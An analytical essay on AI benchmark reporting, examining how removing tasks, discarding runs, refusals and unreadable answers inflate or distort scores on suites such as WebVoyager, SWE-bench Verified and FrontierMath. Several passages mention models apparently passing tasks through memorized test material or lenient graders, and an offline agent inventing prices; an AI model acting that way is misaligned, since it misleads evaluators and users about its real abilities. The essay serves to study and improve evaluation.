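A text-only model would fail nearly all the image questions, so leaving them out raises its score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% on the text questions, which becomes about 7.3% if the image questions count as failures. OpenAI's o1, which accepts images, scored 7.8% on the text questions and would overtake DeepSeek-R1 on the full exam if it passed more than 4.3% of the image questions. GPT-4o, a much weaker model on this exam, seems to have passed about 5% of them, so o1 was probably better on the exam as a whole. Ranking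 the models on either the text questions or the full exam is fair if the report identifies which it used.

Evaluators also use text-only subsets for models that can read images. Sharma and colleagues limited their study to 513 multiple-choice text questions so that they could grade answers automatically and avoid setting up image handling. Several of the models they tested, including GPT-4o, accept images, so the omitted image questions did apply to those models.

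Sharma and colleagues then removed 85 more questions that all 29 models in their final analysis had failed. They wanted to study differences between models, and a question that every model fails shows none. But failure by every model does not by itself make a question inapplicable, and removing these questions raised the average score from about 14% on all 513 questions to 17% on the remaining 428.

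### Web tasks for an agent without network access

Whether a task that needs the live web applies to an agent depends on why the agent cannot complete it. If a company sells the agent for use on isolated computers, the task does not apply. If the agent normally has network access but the laboratory blocked it, the problem is in the test setup. If the agent has a working connection but cannot load a page or get past a cookie notice, it has failed the task.

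However, a task on a website does not always require the web. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) examines WebVoyager, a suite of 643 tasks on 15 live websites such as Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. It estimates that about 15% of the tasks do not make full use of a web agent's abilities, often because the answers are well-known facts. One task asks for the release date of *Guardians of the Galaxy Vol. 3*, which a language model may remember from its training. An offline agent might pass many of these tasks, so removing all 643 could lower its score as well as hide failures.

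Tasks that an offline agent cannot complete can still be useful for testing it. If a user asks for today's flight prices, the agent should explain that it cannot look them up. Inventing a price would be an error that matters to users. The original test, which requires the right price, does not apply, but the evaluator could replace it with one that checks whether the agent admits the limitation. The evaluator should report the two kinds of test separately.

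### Web tasks judged out of date

WebVoyager's tasks run on live websites, so some become impossible when a site changes or a date passes. Its creators have not actively maintained it, so each developer has to decide what to do with the outdated tasks.

Browser Use, a company that makes an open-source web agent, reported a success rate of 89.1% on WebVoyager. In *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, Zunic explains that the company removed 55 tasks and published the list. He describes the removed tasks as impossible, for instance because Apple did not show prices for certain products. The score covers 586 tasks, although removing 55 from WebVoyager's 643 leaves 588.

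Akkil and colleagues dispute this, and say that many of the 55 tasks were merely difficult. They also have an interest in the answer, because they work at or with Emergence AI, which makes a rival agent. Zunic's examples of tasks removed as impossible include finding recipes for chocolate chip cookies. This may refer to a task that asked for a cookie recipe with five stars. Skyvern, another developer, kept that task but lowered the requirement to at least 4.5. Akkil and colleagues think an agent could do the five-star version, though they consider it hard because the agent often has to search through several pages of results.

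The table shows how the removals could affect the rankings. The reported scores and task counts come from *Surfer 2* (Zunic, Akkil and colleagues, 2025), which describes an agent from the company H, and from *WebVoyager*, a leaderboard run by the browser software company Steel.dev. The last column shows the scores with the missing tasks counted first as failures and then as passes.

| Agent | Tasks counted | Reported score | Range on all 643 tasks |
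|---|---|---|---|
| Surfer 2 | 590 | 97.1% | 89.1% to 97.3% |
| Browser Use | 586 | 89.1% | 81.2% to 90.1% |
| Agent Kura | 602 | 87.0% | 81.5% to 87.8% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | 85.8% | 84.7% to 86.0% |
| Convergence | 640 | 82.0% | 81.6% to 82.1% |
| Agent-E with automatic validation | 643 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Browser Use's reported score is almost eight points higher than that of Emergence AI's Agent-E. But if Browser Use had failed every task it left out, the two would be tied. Browser Use would need to pass at least 23 of its 57 uncounted tasks to match Skyvern 2.0's known passes. The ranges also understate the uncertainty, since developers changed some tasks they kept and used different methods to judge success.

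Scores on small subsets are even harder to compare. *WebSight* (2025) reports 68% on a filtered set of 50 tasks and lists it beside other agents' scores on hundreds of tasks. With only 50 tasks, sampling error alone gives that score a margin of about 13 points in either direction, not counting any effect of how the tasks were chosen.

### How much of Browser Use's score came from removal?

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, argued that WebVoyager had made web agents look much better than they were. They built a new suite, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites, and had people judge the results. Browser Use passed 30.0%, 59 points below its WebVoyager score. Counting every missing WebVoyager task as a failure would account for only about eight of those points.

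Xue and colleagues mostly blame WebVoyager itself. A simple agent they wrote, which only searched Google and opened a result, solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks, but only 22 in a comparable sample from their own suite. They also tested WebVoyager's automatic judge, a language model that decides whether an agent succeeded. With GPT-4o, the judge agreed with people on only 71.3% of Browser Use's attempts at tasks from their suite. Browser Use had rechecked its WebVoyager results by hand, but only those the judge marked as failed or uncertain. This could raise its score by correcting false failures, but could not find false passes.

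The 30% figure may somewhat understate Browser Use's performance. Xue and colleagues limited it to 25 steps per task, while Zunic reports that it averaged 36.2 steps on Google Flights tasks and 32.7 on Booking.com. Xue and colleagues also told agents not to use Google Search. The two scores therefore come from tests with different conditions as well as different content.

Xue and colleagues also removed tasks, after finding that 47% of the 650 they examined from an older suite, Mind2Web, were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. Their new suite excludes ambiguous tasks, tasks that websites no longer support and sites with strong bot protection. But they published the same set of tasks for every agent and promised to replace any that later became impossible with new ones of similar difficulty. A developer who wants to compare agents on sites with strong bot protection would need another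 suite.

Evaluators can often repair an old task instead of removing it. *Agent-E* (2024) describes moving expired dates forward by eight months. Akkil and colleagues used a script to set dates relative to the day of the test, such as 20 days ahead. A fixed interval matters because an agent may have to click through more calendar months to reach a distant date. They also replaced easy tasks with harder ones and required agents to use the named website. On this revised suite of 535 tasks, OpenAI's Operator scored 68.6%, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. Because so many things changed, the gap does not measure how much OpenAI's own removals had raised its score.

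Browser Use later took the strictest approach. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller reports 97% on all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks and says the company removed none. He attributes the few failures to unavailable sites, ambiguous instructions and websites that had changed. Keeping such tasks lowers a strong agent's score by only a few points and avoids disputes about removal. Some doubt remains because the company used a judge it had built itself.

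### Human tests adapted for language models

Researchers sometimes give language models tests designed for people, such as intelligence tests and personality questionnaires. Some items in these tests depend on having a body. A text-only model cannot arrange wooden blocks, and a question about a racing heart has no literal answer for a system without a heart. Such items can be clearly inapplicable, but removing them affects what the score means.

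Many human tests rely on norms, which are statistics from a large group of people who took the same test under set conditions. A score of 40 may mean little until the norms show that it is higher than 84% of the group's scores. If an evaluator removes items, the published norms no longer match the test.

Suppose an anxiety questionnaire has 20 items, each worth 0 to 3 points, and a total of 20 or more counts as high. An evaluator removes five items about physical symptoms, and a model scores 15 on the rest. Scaling the score up to 20 items gives 20, which counts as high, but this assumes that the model would have answered the removed items like the others, which makes no sense for symptoms it cannot have. Comparing the unscaled 15 with the original threshold would also be wrong, because the maximum has fallen from 60 to 45.

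The evaluator could instead recalculate the norms from people's answers to the same 15 items, if the publisher has kept them. This would show how the model's answers compare with people's on the shorter questionnaire, but not that the score means the same thing for both. People's answers may reflect how anxious they feel, while a model's could come from patterns in the text it learned from. Stanford AIMS Lab requires that the property being measured causes the differences in scores, and norms cannot establish that.

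Some items are inapplicable because they are too easy. An intelligence test may ask a person to repeat a list of digits from memory, but a language model can usually reread the list in its input. If the evaluator removes only the block puzzles, because the model has no hands, the model is spared a disadvantage but keeps an advantage that has little to do with memory. Akkil and colleagues removed items of the too-easy kind from WebVoyager, cutting tasks that do not meaningfully require the web. A fair review covers tests that a system passes for irrelevant reasons as well as tests it cannot attempt.

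### Exempting a model from a whole battery of tests

Developers can also decide that an entire set of tests does not apply. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the document in which it usually reports a model's safety tests. The company said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning that it did not push the limits of what AI could do. Critics replied that system cards are one of the main ways outsiders learn what safety testing a company has done, and that they matter more for more capable models.

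OpenAI's reason is somewhat persuasive for tests of dangerous abilities. If a stronger model cannot help someone build a weapon, a weaker one probably can't either. The reason is less persuasive for tests of behavior, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. A weaker model can refuse less reliably, and users could send GPT-4.1 such requests like any other model. Those tests therefore applied under the four questions above. Because OpenAI published no test battery for GPT-4.1, it had no pass rate to inflate, but readers also have no results to check.

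The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to justify exemptions. It allows a lighter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. The developer must not foresee materially different risks, and the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant quick benchmarks. The developer must also know of no difference in the model's design, behavior or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. A model that meets these conditions does not need independent outside evaluation for the risk in question.

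An exemption based on a quick benchmark comparison requires some testing, unlike one based on the label "not a frontier model." The comparison still relies heavily on the developer, who runs the benchmarks and judges whether the differences matter. Quick benchmarks may also miss a new risk that a longer evaluation would find.

### Who decides, and when

A system's developer knows its features best but gains the most from a high score. An independent tester has less to gain but may mistake the limits of their own equipment for limits of the system. The suite's owner can apply one decision to every system. Akkil and colleagues prefer this approach for tasks that have become impossible, with the owner officially removing the task and updating the scores of all earlier systems. This works only if the owner still maintains the suite and has each system's individual results.

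The timing of the decision matters as much as who makes it. Blind exclusion means deciding which tests to remove without knowing how the system did on them, so its failures can't influence the choice. The simplest way to do this is to write the exclusion rules, or the full list of removed tests, before the first run.

Some problems, however, appear only during testing. Besides testing agents on MiniWeb, Pham-Dinh and colleagues ran their own agents on WebVoyager, which they reduced from 643 tasks to 536. They first removed 48 tasks that other developers had listed as impossible. They removed another 16 after comparing the texts of the tasks, without looking at the results, and finding that they had run these with outdated wording. The last 43 were all the tasks on Cambridge Dictionary's website, where a security check stopped their browser on nearly every visit, which they could hardly have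 known without trying the site.

They identified the blocked site from two full runs of their own agents. On Cambridge Dictionary, 93% of attempts ended with the agent reporting the security check, compared with at most 2.4% on any other WebVoyager site. They removed the whole site, including any attempts that had succeeded. For Online-Mind2Web, they used an explicit rule and removed every site where at least half the attempts ended at such a barrier, which eliminated 20 tasks on nine sites.

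Pham-Dinh and colleagues state that no removal depended on whether an agent had solved the task. That is true of the wording of their rules, but an attempt that ends at a security check is almost always a failure. Their decisions were therefore only partly blind. They measured the consequences by scoring one agent on both versions of each suite:

| Suite | Full suite | After removals | Removed tasks passed |
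|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 60.3% of 643 | 69.2% of 536 | 17 of 107 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 25.7% of 300 | 26.1% of 280 | about 4 of 20 |

The removals raised the WebVoyager score by 8.9 points. Most of the removed tasks may have been impossible from the researchers' network, but the 17 passes suggest that some were not, unless the automatic judge made mistakes. The Online-Mind2Web score rose by only 0.4 points, because the researchers removed few tasks and the agent's score on the rest was already low. The researchers warn that their scores are not comparable with full-suite scores. Comparisons among their own agents are safer because they tested every agent on the same reduced sets.

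Whether a blocked site counts against an agent also depends on what the developer sells. Browser Use reported 91% on Cambridge Dictionary's tasks in its WebVoyager run, so the site did not stop every agent. The company's later score of 97% on Online-Mind2Web implies about nine failures. Even if all nine were among the 20 tasks that Pham-Dinh and colleagues removed, its agent passed the other 11, according to the company's own judge. Browser Use sells browser infrastructure designed to avoid blocks, so its customers are paying partly for access to sites. For researchers studying how well a small model plans and clicks, a blocked network is more like a fault in the test setup.

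Evaluators can set the rule for removing tests before testing begins, then use it to remove tests as they discover problems. For example, they might decide to remove any site that blocks a person using an ordinary browser on the same network. Someone who has not seen the scores could then apply the rule to every task, including those the system passed. If evaluators find a problem that no rule covers, they can still remove the test, but should publish the score with and without it.

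Even under written rules, excluding tests before seeing any results can still favor the agent. A developer who already knows that an agent struggles with calendars can exclude calendar tasks before the first run. Advance rules therefore work best when someone other than the developer writes them, or when the developer has to justify each one using its own claims to users.

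## Removing tests judged defective

Removing defective tests can leave the reported score too high, even if every removed test has a real fault. Some defects lower scores and others raise them, and evaluators tend to look for the ones that lower scores. The case for removing a defective test still looks simpler than the case for removing an inapplicable one, because a defective test can misjudge any system that attempts it.

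### Mistaken failures and mistaken passes

A test that rejects correct answers lowers the pass rate. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SWE-bench, the larger suite from which OpenAI selected SWE-bench Verified. An issue report describes a function in the scikit-learn library that ignores a setting called `copy`. The grader accepts only solutions that issue a warning in the exact words that the library's developers chose in a discussion the model can't see, so a model could fix the problem sensibly and still fail.

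A test that accepts wrong answers raises the pass rate. For example, a grader that checks only part of a requested feature can pass an incomplete solution.

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tests, but 10 of the passes should have been failures and 10 of the failures should have been passes. Its true score is also 60%, because the errors cancel. The table shows the effect of different ways of handling these errors.

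| Evaluator's action | Passes | Tests counted | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the suite alone | 60 | 100 | 60.0% |
| Remove only the mistaken failures | 60 | 90 | 66.7% |
| Remove both kinds | 50 | 80 | 62.5% |
| Repair the tests and regrade | 60 | 100 | 60.0% |

Removing only the mistaken failures inflates the score by 6.7 points, because the ten undeserved passes still count. Also removing the undeserved passes is fairer, but the score is still 2.5 points too high, because the model deserved to pass half of the 20 removed tests and passed 62.5% of the rest. Repairing the tests gives the right score because every test stays in the count.

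One-sided removal does not always inflate a score. If the suite had the ten mistaken failures but no mistaken passes, the true score would be 70%, and the reported 66.7% would be too low. Removing the ten failures inflates the score only if at least four of the 60 passes are mistaken. An evaluator who audits only failures can't tell whether that is the case, because nobody has checked the passes. Such an audit mostly finds tests that are too strict, though it may find a few lenient graders by chance, since the same grader can reject a correct answer and accept a wrong one.

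### How OpenAI filtered SWE-bench

OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review a random sample of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue description was too vague, and again on whether the grader's unit tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and removed the task if that rating was 2 or 3 on either question, so a single developer could remove a task.

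This filter removed 68.3% of the sample and left about 540 tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of them for SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the longest tasks as possible and picking the others at random. The company acknowledged that such a strict filter had probably removed some sound tasks.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. If the sample was typical of the whole suite, the formula for removal implies that GPT-4o had passed about 8% of the tasks the filter would remove, so those tasks weren't all impossible, though most may have been unfair.

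A strength of this review was that OpenAI sampled tasks at random instead of choosing them by looking at a model's failures. But both rating questions concerned unfair failures, and developers could report an overly lenient grader only in a free-text field for other problems, so the review was more likely to miss tests that accept wrong answers.

The filter also made the suite easier. About 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced developer more than an hour, compared with 9% in SWE-bench Verified. To check whether this shift explained the higher scores, OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a developer would need and compared pass rates within each group.

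Suppose an agent passes 30 of 50 short tasks and 10 of 50 long ones, for a total of 40%. If an evaluator removes half the long tasks at random, the total rises to about 47%, but the agent still passes 60% of the short tasks and about 20% of the long ones. If the evaluator instead removes ten impossible tasks of each length, those two rates rise to 75% and 25%.

OpenAI found that scores rose within difficulty bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which had the most tasks. A shift towards easier tasks alone would not have raised scores within bands. Those scores had stayed about the same on SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset whose creators had selected easier tasks.

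However, scores within a band also rise when reviewers remove fair tasks that are harder than others of similar length. The comparison makes it unlikely that the easier mix explains the whole gain, but it can't show that every removed task was defective.

### An audit of tasks that o3 failed

By February 2026, the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

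The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the grader failed solutions over details that the task did not require. One task, for the code-checking program pylint, failed any solution that did not include a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. In another 26, the grader checked for features that the description left out. For example, a task for the mathematics library SymPy described one fault, but its tests covered three. The remaining seven had other problems.

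The 82 tasks are 59.4% of the audited tasks but 16.4% of the full suite. The true share of defective tasks in the suite could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362. OpenAI selected tasks by failure, so it was likely to find graders that were too strict and miss those that were too lenient. Removing the 82 tasks on this evidence would be like removing only the mistaken failures in the invented example.

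OpenAI described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the company had judged almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign of contamination, meaning that the model had seen test material during training. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 connected the parameter with a particular release of Django, the web framework the task concerned.

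Later scores raise the same doubt. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 of the 500 tasks on Vals AI's leaderboard, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI called flawed. It may have memorized the solutions or guessed the unstated requirements, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict. If it memorized the solutions, repairing the graders would not make its score trustworthy. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the suite and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

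### What maintainers found when they reviewed passes

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the other kind of error in March 2026. It recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a software project accepts, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five AI models and 47 written by people, without knowing which were which.

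The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the automated grader, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. METR based the adjustment on the human patches. The projects had accepted all of these, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them when they saw them again. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower under the maintainers' review than under the automated grader.

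Only some of those 24 points are mistaken passes. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, which SWE-bench Verified does not ask models to avoid. They rejected others for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, and in these cases the grader had accepted a wrong answer. Models also had only one attempt, while a human developer usually revises a patch after comments. METR's result shows that evaluators can't assume there are no mistaken passes, though it does not give their number.

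METR also asked the maintainers to review 31 patches that the grader had rejected, covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue. This result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of the tasks it audited were flawed, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed and asked whether the grader could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether the grader had actually rejected one. METR's sample was also small, and the true share of issues with a wrongly rejected patch could be as high as about 19%.

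A model can fail a defective test with an answer that would also fail a fair one. Removing the defective test then raises the model's score even though its answer was correctly marked wrong. An evaluator who wants to know how much defects have lowered a score therefore needs to inspect the model's answers as well as the tests.

### Automated audits and their precision

Reviewing tests by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use AI agents. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) introduced Auto Benchmark Audit and ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 suites. One agent collects the files for each task. A second agent (Claude Opus 4.7 in the main study) looks for faults in the instructions, the computer environment and the grading, and rates each fault as minor or major. An experienced developer could overcome a minor fault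 with some effort, while a major fault would leave even an expert unable to tell what the grader requires.

The auditor found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The share with major faults ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

The system has two modes. In static mode, the auditor reads only the task, its tests and related files. In trajectory mode, it also reads the test results and records of an agent's attempt, which can expose problems that appear only when the task runs. The 25.7% figure comes from static mode. Wang and colleagues audited eight suites in both modes, and the share of tasks flagged for major faults was on average 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode.

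The researchers measured precision, the share of reported faults that are real, by comparing the findings with faults that others had identified independently. They also had people review samples of the findings. The table gives precision for exact matches alone and for exact and partial matches together.

| Comparison | Findings | Exact | Including partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs by Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers | 24 | 58.3% | 70.8% |
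| Known faults in BixBench | 28 | 50.0% | 71.4% |
| Known faults in ScienceAgentBench | 27 | 40.7% | 51.9% |
| Human review of major faults in 12 suites | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Human review of minor faults in 12 suites | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Human review of major faults in SWE-bench Verified, trajectory mode | 25 | 92% | 96% |

The independent lists give lower figures partly because they are incomplete. The auditor found faults in 11 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that the maintainers' repairs did not cover. Reviewers checked seven of those tasks by hand and confirmed most of the findings. The auditor also missed some known faults, and its findings exactly matched 14 of the 21 that the maintainers had repaired. Human review of its findings can't reveal the faults it missed.

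Wang and colleagues then removed the flagged tasks from public leaderboards. They report that average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. These are almost certainly percentage points rather than relative increases, because the paper charts average changes in points and calculates each leaderboard change by subtraction. For example, it records the leading SWE-bench Verified agent's change from 79.2% to 90.8% as a rise of 11.6.

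These large increases come from removing tasks with major or minor faults. When the researchers removed only those with major faults, the 15 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified gained about five points on average.

The choice between these filters affects whether the new score is a correction. The rescored percentages imply that the wider filter removed about 100 of the 500 tasks, and the narrower one about 36. The leading agent had passed about six of the 36 tasks with major faults and about 27 (42%) of the other 64, which had only minor faults. Many of those 64 were evidently possible, so removing them makes the suite easier as well as cleaner, and the 9.9-point rise probably includes some inflation.

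The wider filter also changed the rankings more. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three agents kept their places, but one agent rose eight places and another fell eight. The two had started only two points apart. With the narrower filter, most agents moved no more than two places. The Terminal-Bench 2 rankings changed more under both filters. Codex with GPT-5.5 stayed first, but ForgeCode with Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from fifth to 12th under the wider filter because it gained less than its rivals. It had apparently passed more of the flagged tasks than they had. It might have handled unclear instructions better, or lenient graders might have helped it, but the rankings alone don't show which.

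In trajectory mode, the auditor can see whether the agent failed, which could also bias its verdicts. Wang and colleagues checked whether it was simply calling failed tasks defective. In most of the suites they compared, passed tasks that the auditor flagged were at least as common in trajectory mode as in static mode. This rules out the simplest form of bias, but the auditor could still be more likely to find fault with a task after seeing a failure. A stronger check would be to show it the same task twice, once with a successful attempt and once with a failed one, and compare its verdicts.

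Static mode avoids the problem because the auditor sees no results, but it misses faults that appear only at run time. On average, it identified as major only 53% of the major faults found in trajectory mode. An evaluator could use static findings to decide which tests to remove, and have someone who doesn't know the scores confirm any additional findings from trajectory mode.

### Broken tasks that models pass

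SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a July 2026 audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. OpenAI judged 200 tasks broken this way, or 27.4% of the suite. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and OpenAI counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

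OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the suite was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The estimate depends on where reviewers set the threshold. Auto Benchmark Audit's static mode found major faults in only 85 of the same 731 tasks, or about 12%. The suite left after removing broken tasks would therefore depend on whose list was used.

This audit looked for lenient graders, which let incomplete solutions pass, as well as strict ones. The engineers identified lenient grading as the main problem in 9.4% of the suite, or about 69 tasks, while the AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. At either rate, lenient graders were common enough to affect the scores noticeably.

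Models had also passed many of the broken tasks. The best score on the suite was 80.3%, or 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Its score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 70.1% to 100%. Removing the broken tasks might lower this model's score, which would be unlikely if only its failures had been audited.

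The engineers formed their own opinions before they saw the automatic analysis, which made them less likely to copy it. But they reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, and "not broken" was not the most common verdict on any of the 286 tasks. The filter may have been very accurate, or the engineers may have expected to find faults in tasks sent to them for review. OpenAI could have tested these explanations by mixing in unflagged tasks without identifying them. Those tasks would also have shown how many defects the filter had missed.

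### Repairing FrontierMath

Epoch AI mostly repaired faulty problems in FrontierMath, its suite of difficult mathematics problems. On May 11, 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid, but had people check them before changing the scores.

The corrected version came out on June 12 and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed only 12, which left 338 of the original 350. If it had removed every faulty problem, only 203 would have remained. The loss would have been especially serious in Tier 4, the hardest group, where 19 of the 50 problems had errors. Epoch AI removed seven of those and corrected the other 12.

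Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores were higher across the board on the new version and rankings were similar. This rise after repair is better evidence that the old suite had underestimated the models than a rise after removal would be, because most of the difficult problems were still there and the models had to answer the corrected versions to gain credit.

However, repair does not explain every increase. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that draws partly on secondary leaderboards, reports that GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4 and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. But a score of 35% is about 17 of the 48 private problems. Even if GPT-5.5 had originally failed all 19 faulty problems and then solved all 12 repaired ones, its score would have reached only about 71%. The figures therefore probably also reflect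 another difference, such as chance variation between runs.

How much work a repair takes depends on the fault. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two earlier repairs from January 2026. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the answers it had saved. The other had a mistake in the question, so models had to attempt it again.

Epoch AI reran that second problem only on models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. This saved money but gave weaker models no chance to gain the point. The effect was small, because one problem in a set of 48 is worth about two percentage points. If more problems were revised, the same policy could widen the gap between strong and weak models.

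### Separating correction from inflation

The most direct way to make an audit fairer is to examine some passes as well. Suppose an evaluator audits all 40 failures in the example at the start of this section and finds ten mistaken, then audits 20 of the 60 passes, chosen at random, and finds three mistaken. That suggests about nine mistaken passes in total and a true score of about 61%, which gives the evaluator a reason not to report 66.7%.

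With only 20 passes checked, the real number of mistaken passes could be anywhere from three to about 20. A larger sample would narrow this range. Evaluators could also concentrate on passes that seem suspicious, such as solutions much shorter than the reference solution, but they would need to check a random sample separately to avoid overestimating how common mistaken passes are.

Another approach is to use results from many models to find suspicious questions, as Truong, Tu and colleagues do in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. They look for questions that do not fit the pattern of results on the rest of a suite. One of their measures extends the Rasch model by multiplying θ − b, the difference between ability and difficulty, by a number called discrimination. If discrimination is negative, stronger models are less likely to pass, possibly because the answer key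 is wrong. For example, with a discrimination of −1 and a difficulty of 0, a model with an ability of 1 has a 27% chance of passing, while a model with an ability of −1 has a 73% chance.

Truong and colleagues applied their measures to nine suites and asked experts to review the flagged questions. In the best case, 84% had clear flaws. The method is harder for a developer to exploit because it does not select questions based on one model's failures. But no single measure found every kind of flaw. The method also can't detect a flaw that makes every model fail a question, because that question shows no difference between models. Even a large collection of language models may share the same mistakes, since many have similar training.

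These methods can flag tests that may be defective, but someone still has to decide which ones are. That person should not know which tests the system under evaluation failed, and should also see some unflagged tests. The decision should rest on a written standard, such as whether several experts could tell from the instructions what a correct answer requires.

Once the list of defective tests is final, the evaluator should repair them where possible and regrade every system, using saved answers unless the repair changes the question, in which case each system must be run again. If a test can't be repaired, the evaluator can remove it for all systems and compare pass rates within difficulty bands before and after. If the rates within bands barely change while the total rises, the removals have mainly made the suite easier. If the rates within bands rise, the evaluator still needs to check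 a sample of the removed tests, because removing fair but difficult tests could also raise them.

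## Discarding runs and inconclusive results

An evaluator can also keep a test in the suite but discard one of its runs. Suppose a system takes each of two tests three times. It passes every run of the first test, but on the second it passes once, fails once and crashes once. If the crash counts as a failure, the second test scores 33% and the average of the two is 67%. If the evaluator discards the crash, the second test scores 50% and the average rises to 75%. Both tests still count, so coverage stays at 100%, and a reader who checks only the number of tests would not notice the discarded run. If all three runs of the second test had crashed, discarding them would have removed the test too.

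Whether discarding a run is fair depends mainly on what went wrong. A malfunction in the tester's equipment is a good reason to discard or repeat the run, but if the system's own behavior spoiled it, the run should usually count as a failure.

### Faults in the equipment and faults in the system

The cause of a crash is not always clear from the log. An agent that starts hundreds of needless processes can exhaust the machine's memory and crash itself, and the log may show the same error as if the machine had too little memory to begin with. Repeating the run helps separate these causes. If the same tests crash again while the others finish, the cause is probably something about those tests or how the system handles them.

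Repeating only the crashed runs can also raise the score. The British government's AI Security Institute describes this risk in *Handling Errors*, part of the manual for Inspect, its widely used program for running AI evaluations. If a bug in an agent makes it crash on certain kinds of input, automatic retries give it extra chances on those inputs. The manual advises testers to check whether retried tests have noticeably different results from the rest.

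Timeouts are harder to attribute because either a slow server or a slow agent can use up the time limit. The record of the run often helps to identify the cause. If the agent issued three commands and spent the rest of the hour waiting for replies, the server was probably too slow. An agent that repeated the same command 400 times was stuck. If the time limit is part of the task, an agent that works too slowly has failed.

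The Inspect manual describes tests that hang again each time testers stop and restart a stuck evaluation. Testers can end this loop by recording the hung runs as errors. If every other test has finished, Inspect then marks the whole evaluation a "success", which means only that it is complete. The hung tests have no score, and they may be the ones the agent handles worst.

Refusals are almost always caused by the system being tested. Desai and colleagues marked them wrong on benchmarks with objectively correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so it could not score above 33.4%. Had they discarded the refusals, its score would have covered only the other 334 questions and could have been as high as 100%.

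A refusal is a failure if the claim is about how often the model gives users a correct answer. If the claim is about what the model knows, neither counting refusals as failures nor discarding them is reliable. Counting them as failures treats unwillingness as ignorance, while discarding them assumes that the model knows as much about the questions it refused as about those it answered. AOS-Bench left out only two refusals, too few to affect its results much, but the same policy on WMDP would have discarded two thirds of the evidence.

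### Answers that the grader cannot read

An answer in the wrong format may be the model's fault, the tester's, or both. For many multiple-choice questions, Desai and colleagues told models to reply with a single letter and allowed only five tokens. A model that began "As an AI system..." ran out of tokens before it reached an answer. It had not followed the instruction, but it might have given a valid answer with a longer limit.

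When a model's unreadable replies suggested that an answer would have followed, the researchers repeated those questions to try to bring the share of unreadable answers on that benchmark below 10%. This did not always work, and they dropped a model's score on a benchmark if more than 75% of its answers remained unreadable. The rule suits their study, which compared how benchmarks rank models, because a score based on a few readable answers would be mostly noise. But in a ranking meant for buyers, a model that could not follow the format would be left out instead of ranked last.

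Asking again when an answer is unreadable can also raise a score considerably. Suppose a model gives a readable answer 60% of the time, and 75% of its readable answers are correct. Its pass rate on the first attempt is 45%. If these rates are the same for every question, two more rounds would reduce the unreadable answers from 40% to 6.4% and raise the pass rate to about 70%. More rounds would bring it closer to 75%, the same result as discarding every unreadable answer.

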